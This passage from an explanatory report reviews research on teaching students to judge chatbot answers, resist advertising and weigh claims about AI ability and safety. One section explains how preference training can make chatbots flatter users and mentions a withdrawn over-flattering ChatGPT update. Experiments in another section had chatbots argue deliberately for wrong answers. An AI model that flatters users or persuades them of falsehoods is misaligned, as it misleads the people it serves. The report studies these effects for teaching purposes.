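In the group whose AI gave sensible confidence scores, participants accepted 48% of the wrong answers in the first ten rounds and 18% in the last ten. They rejected 28% of the right answers at first and 10% at the end. Over-reliance and under-reliance both fell, whereas the only clear effect of the short text in Estonia was to increase under-reliance.

People also learned to discount an overconfident AI, and their share of correct judgments rose from 55% to 87%. Learning was much harder for the group in which high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of that group were still right no more than 60% of the time.

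Students would find it harder to judge a chatbot's answers. The confidence scores in this experiment separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect user could have judged 97% correctly. Chatbots don't usually show such a score, and a confident tone is a poor substitute. Students have to use weaker clues, such as the subject or whether the chatbot searched the web, and would probably need more practice to learn them. They also need a minute or more to read and judge each answer, so 50 rounds could fill two lessons.

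Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied something closer to normal chatbot use. In one of their experiments, 420 undergraduates answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability. About half then discussed five of these questions with a chatbot, while the others saw only one-line hints. For the first four questions, the researchers instructed the chatbot to argue either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. On the fifth question, which participants had answered correctly with 95% confidence on average, it always argued for the wrong answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

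| Chatbot's record on the first four questions | Accepted the wrong fifth answer, with feedback | Accepted it, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no clear difference. With feedback, people became wary of a chatbot that had misled them, but they also accepted the wrong answer more often from one that had been right. Each group had at least 39 people, so the 29-point gap (67% against 38%) is unlikely to be due to chance.

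People had good reason to trust a chatbot with a perfect record, especially since the rules forbade looking anything up. But the feedback taught them only how far to trust this chatbot in general, not how to notice the exception. A teacher who lets a chatbot answer ten easy questions correctly may be training the class to accept the eleventh answer. It would be better to mix right and wrong answers of the same kind and, before revealing which are right, ask students what they would check.

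In another experiment, Jones and colleagues chose a last question that participants were unsure about. Even after feedback had shown that the chatbot's previous four answers were wrong, 61% of participants accepted its next one. All participants had read a warning that the chatbot might be wrong and that they should think critically. The chatbot was trying hard to persuade them, which a homework helper normally wouldn't do, so the acceptance rates are probably higher than they would be among students in class.

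Feedback can fail in different ways. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes people who don't change their view of an AI system, people who change it too little, and people who change it but go on relying on the system as before. The practice round described above can help a teacher see which has happened, because students write down both an estimate and a decision. If a student's estimates for history fall to 50% but she still accepts every history answer, she needs a habit of checking, not more evidence that the chatbot makes mistakes.

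### A two-hour workshop in France

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested practice of this kind with students aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school. The two-hour workshop began with an explanation of how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong or incomplete. The class then discussed common problems in chatbot answers. In small groups, students received a task and a prompt (the request typed into a chatbot) and predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer. They then tried the prompt, judged the answer, and improved the prompt or continued the conversation if necessary.

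The workshop had students predict, judge and decide. The published description doesn't mention students learning whether they had judged correctly, so the study can't show what feedback adds.

Two days later, 76 of these students and 40 who had not attended the workshop each solved six science problems with a chatbot. The problems were on paper, so that students couldn't paste them in. Each came with a suggested prompt, which students could use or replace. Three of the six prompts were good and three left out important information, but students didn't know this. For each problem, they rated the chatbot's answer, could ask a follow-up question, and wrote a final answer in their own words.

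| | Taught students (76) | Untaught students (40) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a vague prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up after accepting a vague prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Sensitivity to the quality of prompts | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The clearest change was that taught students asked follow-up questions about twice as often. They also accepted fewer vague prompts, but they accepted slightly fewer good ones too, so part of the change could be that they were more reluctant to accept any prompt. The difference in their ability to tell good prompts from vague ones could be due to chance.

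The taught students' extra reluctance did not obviously harm them, however. Untaught students scored about four points lower when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they accepted it, whereas taught students scored slightly higher when they replaced it. Doubting a good prompt hurts students who can't write a better one, and the workshop had given the taught students practice in writing prompts.

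The workshop also made students' verdicts on the chatbot's answers depend more on the quality of the prompt. Clerc and colleagues interpret this as more accurate judgment, because they had checked that good prompts usually produced good answers and vague prompts poor ones. But they kept no transcripts, to protect students' privacy, so they could not compare each verdict with the answer the student saw. Vague prompts mostly lead to generic or incomplete answers, so the result is better evidence that students noticed when an answer was insufficient than that they noticed false statements. The workshop did not teach students to check facts against outside sources, and the test did not measure this skill.

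The difference in final scores is small, about 0.3 SD. Its margin of error is nearly 0.4 SD, even before accounting for whole classes taking the workshop together. The difference was only just significant in the researchers' own test, which compares ranks instead of averages.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The school assigned classes according to the timetable rather than by chance, and nobody measured students' science ability beforehand. Another 27 students, roughly a quarter of the taught group, attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were less motivated than their classmates, their absence made the workshop look more effective than it was. The untaught group had only one session to attend, so its students couldn't drop out between sessions.

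We also don't know whether the habits lasted longer than two days, or how much they would help with newer chatbots. Students mainly used GPT-4o mini, and some used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 nano or GPT-3.5 Turbo when it wasn't available. At home, a student can photograph the whole exercise instead of summarising it in a prompt, which makes missing information less of a problem. Judging whether the answer is good enough, and asking again if it isn't, should remain useful with any chatbot.

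### What students say and what they do

Before attempting the science problems, all the French students filled in two questionnaires. One asked about AI, including whether they knew ChatGPT's limits and considered its answers reliable. The other asked how they plan and monitor their own learning. Neither set of answers predicted how students used the chatbot or how well they did. The correlations with the final score were 0.01 and 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A study of 116 students could miss a weak relationship, but not a strong one.

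An earlier study by some of the same researchers did find that students who said they monitored their own learning more closely, or who viewed AI more critically, tended to choose better prompts and ask more follow-up questions. So teachers may sometimes learn something from questionnaires, but these can't replace a test of what students do.

Questionnaires can also mislead schools about whether a lesson has worked. In the French study, students' answers to the AI questionnaire barely changed after the workshop, although they behaved clearly differently from untaught students. The Romanian course on AI-made content raised questionnaire scores, but nobody observed whether students checked anything. A school that relied on questionnaires would choose the Romanian course without knowing which one made students more careful.

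Teenagers may also overrate their knowledge of AI. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 152 students at three Shanghai schools and interviewed 15 of them. Students' ratings of their own AI literacy were not clearly related to how much they trusted chatbots. Most interviewees said they understood AI fairly well, but when asked how it works, they could say only that it can chat or answer questions.

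This shows that they could not explain AI, which is different from being unable to judge its answers. Students in the American summer course could explain invented references after their lesson, but some still handed in links that didn't exist. Qiu and colleagues also report that 14 of the 15 students had received unsatisfactory answers, including made-up ones, but many blamed the way they had asked. A student who blames the prompt won't learn much about the chatbot from its errors. Lessons on writing better prompts could encourage this unless students also see good prompts produce wrong answers.

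People can also rely on a source they say they trust less. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who trusted teaching assistants more than AI but turned to AI more often, because it was always available and nobody would judge them for asking. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who received no feedback accepted the last answer just as often from a chatbot that had been wrong every time as from one that had been right every time, even though they rated the first chatbot as less accurate in a survey afterwards. If students say after a lesson that they trust chatbots less, the teacher still doesn't know whether any of them will use chatbots differently.

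### Practice in writing prompts and finding errors

Some lessons do give students immediate feedback, but on their prompts. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Use AI for Learning*, developed an online module and tried it in 11 secondary school classrooms. Students read about a situation, such as having a geography quiz the next day, and wrote a prompt to get help with it. After they saw the chatbot's answer, a second AI program marked the prompt and explained the mark. Students could then try again or move on.

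In the first six classrooms, which were not compared with an untaught group, students became more confident that they knew how to use AI for learning. Their average score on a six-question test stayed at 4.4, although many had started with little room to improve. The share of prompts that included useful background information rose from 4% in the first exercise to only 11% in the third.

More confidence without a higher score is a warning sign in a lesson partly about calibration. The automatic marking is another risk, because it matched human markers' judgements of relevance on 98% of prompts, but their judgements of whether the purpose was clear on only 85%. Teachers told students that the program could make mistakes. Practice in judging a chatbot's answers would be safer with questions whose answers the teacher has already checked, because a wrong correction would teach students to doubt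 a right answer or accept a wrong one.

*Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), a randomized trial in a university programming course, also found that brief instruction improved the prompts students wrote for learning. A better prompt makes a good answer more likely, but the student still has to judge the answer.

Students can also practise by looking for errors in an answer. In *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations*, Dang and Nguyen describe a coursework question in which 211 economics students in London had to find false information in ChatGPT's answers. The students later received the solutions. The paper reports 20% in one place as the share who failed to find the errors and in another as the share who succeeded, so we can't tell whether the task was easy or hard.

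A graded search for errors has two drawbacks as practice for everyday use. Students know there are errors to find, and they get no marks for recognising a correct answer. A teacher could fix both by including some correct answers without saying how many. The research provides little evidence of what students do when nobody has told them to look for errors, and *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) describes research on students' own experience of such errors as limited.

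### The Chongqing trial

*Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026) reports a trial in Chongqing, China, that used a much better test of when students accept advice. The trial involved 480 second-year students in 24 classes at three vocational colleges. Each of six teachers taught four classes, and a computer randomly assigned one to get a chatbot, one to get a set of written prompts for thinking a decision through, one to get both and one to get neither. All the classes followed the same career-planning course, with four weekly 45-minute training sessions.

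The written prompts, called TRACE, led students through five steps: defining the decision, reviewing the evidence and its gaps, comparing alternatives, clarifying what mattered most, and then acting and updating their view. Students got the full prompts at first and less help in each later session, until only a brief cue was left. Teachers often withdraw support gradually like this so that students learn to manage without it. Students who use a procedure only when a worksheet prompts them are unlikely to use it at home.

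After the support had ended, the students who had trained with the chatbot judged ten pieces of AI advice. Some of the advice was correct, and the rest contained a factual error, ignored a constraint, conflicted with the person's values or lacked necessary information. Students succeeded on an item only if they treated the advice appropriately, reached a suitable final judgment and gave an adequate explanation, so a student who rejected everything would fail the items with correct advice. Xiong also recorded how often students corrected a wrong first judgment after seeing the advice, and how often they abandoned a right one.

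Practice should include correct advice because students do reject it. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT for a quiz. In 46 of them (15%), students ignored a correct suggestion and gave a wrong answer. In another 66 (21%), they followed correct guidance but still got the question wrong, which is a good reason to score the final judgment as well.

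Schools can't yet learn from the Chongqing trial whether gradually withdrawing support works. The registry entry contains no results, and no paper reporting them seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Xiong registered the trial on 30 August, more than three months after the students' data were complete. Xiong says an internal plan had named the two main outcomes and that the answer key was final before recruitment began. But the plan isn't public, so readers won't be able to check whether the published analysis follows it.

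In the classes that used both the chatbot and TRACE, 114 of 120 students took the advice test, compared with 103 of 120 in the classes that used only the chatbot. If weaker students were more likely to miss it, the results, when they come, will make TRACE look less useful than it was. The main comparison also involves only six classes in each group. If a tenth of the variation lies between classes, it can reliably detect only effects of about 0.6 SD or larger, though comparing classes with the same teacher should help somewhat.

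### Trials in England in 2027

On 27 November 2026, the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds trials in English schools, announced three randomized trials of AI tools. The trials will run in the spring and summer of 2027 and examine what happens when pupils hand over some of their thinking to AI, which researchers call cognitive offloading.

Two of the trials will test a guided mode, in which the chatbot is meant to help pupils work through a problem. One will compare six weeks of Google Gemini's guided mode with the usual support for Year 9 maths homework, in up to 51 schools. The other will compare guided AI, ordinary AI and no AI for Year 10 science revision, in up to 63 schools. Both will measure what pupils have learned, but not how well they judge the chatbot's answers.

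The third, led by the University of Leeds, is more relevant here. In up to 20 schools, Year 9 pupils will study biology with or without AI tools. About three weeks later, researchers will test what the pupils remember. The researchers will also explore how well pupils judge when to hand a task to AI. The trial could show how much teaching pupils need in this skill and give later trials a way to measure it, though it will not teach the skill itself.

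Knowing when to hand a task to a chatbot is different from knowing when to accept its answer. A pupil who correctly predicts that a chatbot will label a diagram of a cell perfectly, and accepts the result, has judged the chatbot well. But she may still have made a poor decision if she was supposed to learn the parts of the cell. None of the practice described in this section gives students feedback on whether to use the chatbot for a task, and they would often discover the mistake only weeks later, in a test without it.

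## Teaching about the interests behind AI

Practice with a chatbot can show students how often it is right, but it teaches them little about the people who want to influence their opinion of it. A company may want students to subscribe, and a campaigner may want them to support a ban. Media literacy teachers often tell students to ask who profits from a message. None of the trials described here tested whether this question helps students judge AI, so the closest evidence comes from lessons about advertising and junk food.

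### Three steps that can fail separately

Persuasion knowledge is what people know about attempts to influence them. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) described how people develop this knowledge and use it to cope with advertisers and salespeople. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) defines it as familiarity with common marketing tactics, together with people's assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them.

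Suppose a girl watches a video in which her favourite YouTuber praises a homework chatbot and offers a discount code. She first has to recognise that this is advertising. Then she has to understand that its purpose is to sell subscriptions, so the YouTuber has a reason to leave out the chatbot's mistakes. Finally, she has to adjust her response, perhaps by trying the free version on last week's homework before she pays.

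She can fail at any of these steps. She may take the video for friendly advice, or recognise an advertisement but assume it is only meant to inform her. She may understand all of this and still buy the subscription because she likes the YouTuber. She can also overcorrect and decide the chatbot must be useless.

Children usually learn the first step long before the others. *Leveling Up to Literacy* (Givens, 2020) cites research in which three-year-olds could reliably tell television advertisements from programmes, while other studies found that children understand that an advertisement is meant to inform before they understand that it is meant to persuade. Givens also describes a study of games that advertise a brand, in which children who knew who was behind the game, and why, responded to the brand much like children who didn't.

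### What advertising lessons change

Lessons can improve the first two steps. O'Rourke, Miller and Dunne ran a small randomized trial of four lessons for children aged 8 to 11 (*Increasing the Advertising Literacy of Primary School Children in Ireland*). The children learned more about the persuasive and selling intent of marketing messages.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, made an online game called Admongo. It teaches players to ask who is responsible for an advertisement, what its message actually is and what it is meant to get them to do. In 2016 the Commission tested the game on children aged 8 to 12, who played at home. Givens reports that the 390 children who played before taking a 25-question test got 79% of the questions right, while the 401 who took it without playing got 69% right, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations.

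However, 81% of the children assigned to the game dropped out before finishing the test, compared with 37% of the others. Those who stayed in the game group came from richer families on average. After adjusting for income and other measured differences, the gain was about nine percentage points, but unmeasured differences could also have affected the result. If the game had no effect on the children who dropped out, the average gain among everyone assigned to it was less than two percentage points, or under half a question.

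The children also had to find all the advertisements in a cartoon scene. Players found 46% of them and the others found 30%. But the test did not record how often children picked something that wasn't an advertisement, so a child who clicked on everything would have got full marks.

The school course Ad Masters aimed to change how children cope with advertising, whereas Admongo's makers did not aim to make children resist it. In a cluster-randomized trial with 704 children aged 7 to 12, those who took Ad Masters understood advertisers' tactics better, both immediately afterwards and three months later. The trial found no effect on how often the children used this knowledge against advertisements or on how susceptible they were to advertising.

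Whether children use what they know may depend on their existing attitudes. De Jans, Hudders and Cauberghe (2017), in *Advertising literacy training*, taught children about product placement, in which a company gets its brand shown inside a programme or film. The training improved their understanding, and the improvement lasted at least a week. But this understanding affected requests for the product only among children who didn't much like advertising.

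A stronger warning can change attitudes too. Rozendaal, Buijs and van Reijmersdal (2016), in *Strengthening Children’s Advertising Defenses*, showed 159 Dutch pupils aged 8 to 10 part of a television series, followed by a commercial for the chocolate spread Nutella. Before the commercial, a cartoon monster warned some of the children that commercials are meant to make people like and buy products. Others heard that commercials are not always fair and sometimes contain untrue claims. A comparison group got no warning.

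The first warning had no clear effect, perhaps because it told children what they already knew. They answered 3.4 on average when asked whether the commercial was on television to make them buy Nutella, on a scale from 1 ("no, certainly not") to 4 ("yes, certainly"). The second warning made children more sceptical of the commercial, and children who were more sceptical wanted Nutella less.

This doesn't show that they judged the commercial better. Rozendaal and colleagues measured scepticism by asking, for example, whether the commercial was lying, but the scores did not depend on whether it actually was. The warning may only have made them more suspicious in general, which could still help a parent who wants a child to ask for less chocolate spread.

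Milder reminders have had less effect. *Testing the Effectiveness of a Disclosure in Activating Children’s Advertising Literacy* found that a label disclosing advertising in video blogs did not make children more critical. Self-control may also matter. Hoek et al. (2020) found that thinking about a commercial as advertising was linked to a weaker automatic desire for the product only in children with good impulse control. Thinking about it this way made no difference to what children said they wanted.

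Some evidence from outside schools is more hopeful. In *Food Advertising Literacy Training Reduces the Importance of Taste*, a pilot study, children had four training sessions in a week, two in a laboratory and two at home. Afterwards, taste mattered less to them when they chose between foods. But they were choosing between pictures, which is easier than turning down a snack, and they saw the same pictures before and after the training.

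### Junk food and rebellion in Texas

Two trials in Texas measured real food choices. Christopher Bryan, David Yeager and colleagues thought that teenagers have little interest in warnings about future health, but that many care about fairness and making their own decisions. So they presented healthy eating as a way to stand up to companies that engineer addictive snacks and market them to young children.

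*Harnessing adolescent values to motivate healthier eating* (Bryan, Yeager and colleagues, 2016) describes the first trial, which randomly assigned 536 eighth-graders to this message, ordinary health education or material unrelated to food. The next day, their principal offered them snacks and drinks in a setting that seemed unconnected to the lesson, and the researchers measured what they chose. *We're Not Going to Eat It* (2016), the researchers' own account in Life & Letters, reports a 9% reduction in junk food.

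The second trial followed more than 360 eighth-graders at one suburban school for three months. Half had ordinary health education, while the others read about the food industry's methods and then altered real advertisements to make them true. The Counter's *Teen rebels reject junk food* reports that one student wrote "He's doing it for money" over a picture of the rapper Drake promoting Sprite. The researchers did not have to rely on students' own reports, because the school gave them a record of every student's cafeteria purchases.

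Boys who had the lesson about the industry bought 31% less unhealthy food and drink than boys in the comparison group, according to Chicago Booth's *New study finds simple way to inoculate teens against junk food marketing*. Both boys' and girls' gut reactions to junk food marketing became more negative, but girls bought about the same amounts after either lesson.

The researchers suspect that ordinary health education helped girls by mentioning calories, which can trigger social pressure to be thin. If so, both lessons may have improved girls' choices. But it's also possible that neither did, and the trial had no group without a lesson to check this against. The result for boys also needs repeating, since it comes from one school and probably from only about 90 boys in each group.

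The main attempt to repeat the lesson took place in Spain. *Effects of a Values Alignment Intervention on the Improvement of Eating Habits* (2025) randomly assigned classes totaling 592 students, aged 14 on average, to a shortened version of the lesson or to ordinary health education.

| Trial | Lesson | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, first trial | Reading about the food industry | Snack choice the next day | 9% less junk food |
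| Texas, second trial | 100 minutes over two days | Cafeteria purchases for three months | Boys bought 31% less unhealthy food and drink, girls about the same |
| Spain | 50 minutes in one session | Students' own reports after one week and three months | More fruit and vegetables after a week but not after three months, no clear effect on unhealthy food |

In Spain, according to the researchers' statistical model, students' daily fruit and vegetable intake rose by only about 0.2 portions a week after the lesson, relative to the comparison group. Three months after the lesson, it was about 0.2 portions below where it had started, again relative to the comparison group. The paper's abstract reports that healthy eating became more appealing, but its results section describes a slight fall in appeal after a week, followed by a recovery.

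This result is disappointing, but it isn't a failed replication by the standard set out earlier, because the lesson was half as long and the researchers relied on self-reports. They also analysed boys and girls together, which would dilute an effect that exists only in boys. When the researchers asked students why they ate unhealthy food, the most common answer was that it tasted better, and learning about a company's motives doesn't change how food tastes.

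Bryan took the idea from Truth, a nationwide American campaign launched in 1998 that exposed the tobacco industry's practices. Truth's own effect on teenage smoking is harder to work out, because nobody randomly assigned teenagers to see the campaign and cigarette prices rose sharply around the same time.

The Texas trials are better evidence that teenagers can act on what they learn about an industry. But the researchers wanted students to turn away from junk food, and counted any shift in that direction as a success. Chatbots have no equivalent measure, because using them less isn't the same as judging them better. Drake was presumably paid to promote Sprite, but that doesn't show whether anything he said about it was false.

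### Who gains from what people say about AI

Companies that sell chatbot subscriptions have a reason to present the paid version as much better than the free one. They can also sell advertising, and OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT in the United States. Advertising practices differ between chatbots and change quickly, so a class should look up whether the chatbot it uses carries ads and how the company labels them. The experiment with video blogs suggests that a label alone won't make students more critical.

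A less obvious interest, in pleasing users, affects the answers themselves. Developers often ask people to compare a chatbot's answers, then train it to produce more of the kind they prefer. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so this training can teach a chatbot to flatter its users even if nobody at the company intends it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made it too flattering. Pleasing answers can also help a company's business, at least for a while, by bringing users back.

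Students don't need to know anything about a company's motives to test whether its chatbot tends to agree with users. Half the class tells the chatbot they think a poem is about grief and asks if they're right. The other half asks the same question but says the poem is about war. If the chatbot warmly agrees with both halves, students learn that its agreement is poor evidence for their interpretation.

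Companies also speak to investors and politicians. A company looking for investment has a reason to exaggerate what its next system will do, while one that wants lighter rules has a reason to play down the dangers. These interests can conflict, and a warning that a system is dangerously powerful may help to sell it by making it sound impressive. A company may also support strict rules because it can afford to follow them and its smaller rivals can't.

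Critics of AI have interests too. A campaign group may raise more money when its supporters are frightened. A researcher who finds a new danger may get funding to study it, and one who has spent years arguing that AI is overrated has a reputation to protect. Journalists need readers, and organisations that sell AI training benefit when schools believe they need it. Students who learn only about the companies' interests will distrust reassuring claims and trust alarming ones too much.

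### Why an interest doesn't make a claim false

A claim is weaker evidence when the person making it has an interest in others believing it, because they would have a reason to make it whether or not it was true. Imagine 100 educational chatbots, of which 40 raise students' grades. Independent researchers report a benefit for 36 of those 40 and mistakenly report one for six of the 60 that don't work. The companies that make the chatbots report a benefit for all 40 that work and for 36 of those that don't.

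| Who reports a benefit | Chatbots that work (40) | Chatbots that don't work (60) | Share of these reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers | 36 | 6 | 86% |
| The companies | 40 | 36 | 53% |

Before hearing any report, a student should give a chatbot a 40% chance of working. An independent report of a benefit raises that to 86%, while a company's raises it only to 53%. The company's report is therefore weak evidence in the chatbot's favour. Even if the companies reported a benefit for all 100 chatbots, the chance would stay at 40%. A student who rejects every favourable company report will reject 40 true ones to avoid 36 false ones.

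The example also shows why it's useful to notice when people speak against their own interest. The companies in it admit that 24 of the chatbots have no benefit, and they are right every time. Real admissions are less reliable, since a company may confess to a minor fault to seem honest.

When a source has a stake in the outcome, it makes sense to look for evidence that doesn't depend on that source. The Lincoln study of lateral reading, for example, had Google funding, but a separate Canadian study also showed that students could learn the method, so someone who had dismissed the Lincoln study because of its funding would have been wrong on that point.

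Lessons about interests can make students cynical if they only expose motives. Almost everyone who knows much about AI has some interest in what others believe about it, so students who treat any interest as proof of dishonesty will have almost no informed person left to believe. Students may also apply the rule only to people they already dislike. Depending on whether they love or hate chatbots, they can dismiss every critic as an attention-seeker or every company as greedy, without looking at any evidence.

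Some of these lessons ask students to rewrite advertisements, which could encourage this. Nelson et al. describe a song from Jamaica that changes Kentucky Fried Chicken's slogan from "so good" to "no good" to draw attention to the food's health effects. The song supplies information the advertisement left out, but the new slogan is as one-sided as the old one. A teacher could then ask students which parts of the original advertisement were true and how they would find out.

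A test for cynicism would vary the strength of the evidence separately from the source's interest in the claim. Students could read four claims about a chatbot, two from its maker and two from a university with no stake in it. One claim from each source would rest on a fair comparison and the other on reports from a few enthusiastic users. Students with good judgment would trust the maker's well-supported claim more than the university's poorly supported one. Cynical students would reject both of the maker's claims. None of the advertising or food trials described here included a test like this.

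### Two trials in China

Two large Chinese trials deal more directly with AI, but neither had published effects that would help here. *Promoting Middle School Students’ Ethical Awareness of AI* is a cluster-randomized trial of a school workshop with 1,500 students in urban China. The summary for a conference in April 2026 gives no effect sizes. It reports that preliminary findings from students and the school principal suggest a critical need for such workshops, but that doesn't show whether students learned anything from this one.

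The main outcome is ethical awareness, which differs from the ability to judge claims. A student may become more aware that AI can invade people's privacy or treat them unfairly and still not know whether a particular company's privacy promise is reliable. The summary mentions no measure of whether students can identify who benefits from a claim or adjust their trust in it appropriately.

The second trial measures behaviour as well as attitudes. *Cultivating Agency in the AI Era* (Zeyang Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a registered plan to randomly assign about 60 classes, with 3,000 seventh- and eighth-graders, to a 45-minute lesson or their usual timetable. The lesson is meant to help students use AI with a purpose of their own. Afterwards, researchers record whether students check facts in AI-made content and look for the reasons behind an AI system's direct answers. Students can win school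 supplies for doing well, which gives them more reason to make an effort than a questionnaire does.

The registry entry, last updated in March 2026, contains no results. It is also inconsistent, as one part lists 25 classes in each group and calls the lesson an "anti-fraud module". If 60 classes take part and a tenth of the variation in scores lies between classes, the trial can reliably detect effects of about 0.25 SD or more. An effect of that size would be large for a single lesson, especially at the planned test three months later.

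The fact-checking task could still provide useful evidence about over-reliance if it includes correct content as well as errors. But the listed outcomes don't cover commercial or political interests, and the lesson promotes a view that suits people who sell AI. It teaches students to see AI as a tool that adds to human abilities rather than a competitor that will replace them. That may be true for many jobs and false for others, so students could reasonably ask what evidence supports it and who would like them to believe it.

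## Judging claims about what AI can do and how safe it is

The Chinese lesson teaches, as a useful attitude, that AI will help workers rather than replace them, but this is also a prediction about what AI will be able to do. Students come across many claims like this, some admiring and some alarming, and can't settle them by checking a single chatbot answer. None of the trials described here had students judge claims about AI's abilities or safety. The lesson below is therefore an inference from trials on health claims, websites, advertising and chatbot answers, and it may not work.

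### Seven questions

The lesson consists of seven questions that students ask about a claim. Some have much better support than others.

| Question | Closest evidence | Strength of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly is the claim? | Informed Health Choices students were better at picking apart a health claim from daily life | One team, with a marking scheme it had not validated |
| Compared with what? | Informed Health Choices lessons on fair comparisons | Large randomized trials in three countries, but only on health claims |
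| How often did someone test it? | The same lessons | The same |
| Who tested it, and what do they gain? | Lessons on advertising and the food industry | Students learned about motives, but often behaved no differently |
| What does an independent source say? | Lateral reading courses in the United States and Canada | Repeated by a second team, mostly without random assignment |
| How sure should I be? | Practice with feedback on an AI system's answers | Good for adults, little from classrooms |
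| What would change my mind? | None of the trials | Untested |

Seven questions are a lot for a short course, and the older meta-analysis of media literacy programmes found that programmes with more components did worse. A teacher with four hours could spend the first two on the questions about the exact claim, the comparison and the number of tests, and add the others later. In every session, students would judge a few new claims, some of them well supported, and write down how confident they are before learning how good the evidence for each claim is.

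### A claim about ability

Suppose a student reads that AI now gets 98% of easy questions right. The figure has a basis in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The 98% is the score of the best of the 18 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answering on a single try without web search or other tools. The weakest model scored 69%. So "AI" in the claim could mean a system that gets about one question in 45 wrong or one that gets nearly one in three wrong, and the student needs to know which one she is using.

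Next she needs to compare the models with people. Four people tried the original version of each question, without calculators or search engines, and got 91% right. The best models did better on a single try. The comparison is rough. The researchers removed questions that fewer than three of the four people had solved, which raised the human score. They also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. This lowered the models' scores, so the best model's 2% failure rate on the test is probably higher than its failure rate on easy questions in general.

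A model's score also depends on how many times it has to answer correctly. Kelly and colleagues wrote three close variants of each question, for example by changing the names or the layout of the picture, and asked each model every version six times. From the results, they calculated how often a model would get the original and all three variants right four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but passed this stricter test on an average of 86% of the question groups.

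A model's mistakes are concentrated in certain questions, and it gets most others right every time. It therefore gives 16 correct answers in a row much more often than the 61% (0.97^16) expected if each try independently had a 97% chance of being right. Students can learn where to expect these mistakes. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from misreading pictures, such as by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction.

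The researchers work for Google, which makes some of the tested models. That gives them a reason to favour Google, but OpenAI's models took the first two places. The choice of questions is a less obvious problem. The researchers looked for questions that AI gets wrong by using seven earlier models, three from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share the weaknesses of older ones from the same company, the test may be a little easier for OpenAI's models. The ranking of companies is therefore less certain than the finding that all the models are less reliable over many tries than on one.

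A student looking for independent evidence could find Epoch AI, a research group that gives AI models tasks from its own staff's work and marks the results by the standard it expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. On the easy questions, Fable 5.1 had come 14th and GPT-6 Astra fourth. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later round, including GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard.

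These results don't contradict the 98%, because counting mugs and planning a research project are very different tasks. Hong and colleagues point out that standard tests favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. Real work also requires a model to gather context and handle complications. Brand and Burnham (2026) had already warned in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even tests built from professional tasks are too self-contained to show that AI can take over a whole job.

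A model that wins a broad test can still have clear weaknesses. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as finance, law and chip design, but judged it bad at software engineering. A student who has read this should distrust any claim that one model is the best unless the person making it names the tasks.

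She could trust AI too much or too little. GPT-6.2 Astra passed the 16-answer test 98% of the time on mathematical and rule-following questions. If she believes that figure too readily, she may let a chatbot count the tablets in a photo, which is the kind of task these models are worst at. If she has read only that AI fails at counting mugs, she may refuse to let it check her algebra. She could misread Epoch's results in the same two ways. A model that falls short of an employee's standard can't yet replace the employee, but it may still save them hours if it meets two-thirds of the marking scheme's requirements.

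After all this, the student could reasonably be about 95% sure that the best models get nearly all questions like these right on one try. She should be much less sure about the free chatbot on her phone. She should also write down what would change her mind, such as a new model or a test by outsiders. Outsiders can check only part of the current test, because Google has published just 112 of its 544 questions.

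### A claim about safety

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. A library is ready-made code that many other programs use. A student might see this reported under the headline "AI proves software is safe", and to judge that claim would mainly need to find out what "safe" means.

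Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, explains that the libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of strange inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can never try every input. There are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible files of only ten bytes, and testing them all at a million per second would take some 38 billion years. A proof can cover every possible input. The announcement matters because such proofs used to take experts years.

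According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test program feeds data into a library. They show that the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Attackers can often use memory errors to take control of a computer.

| What the proofs cover | What they leave out |
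|---|---|
| 239 test entry points | Other ways of using the same libraries |
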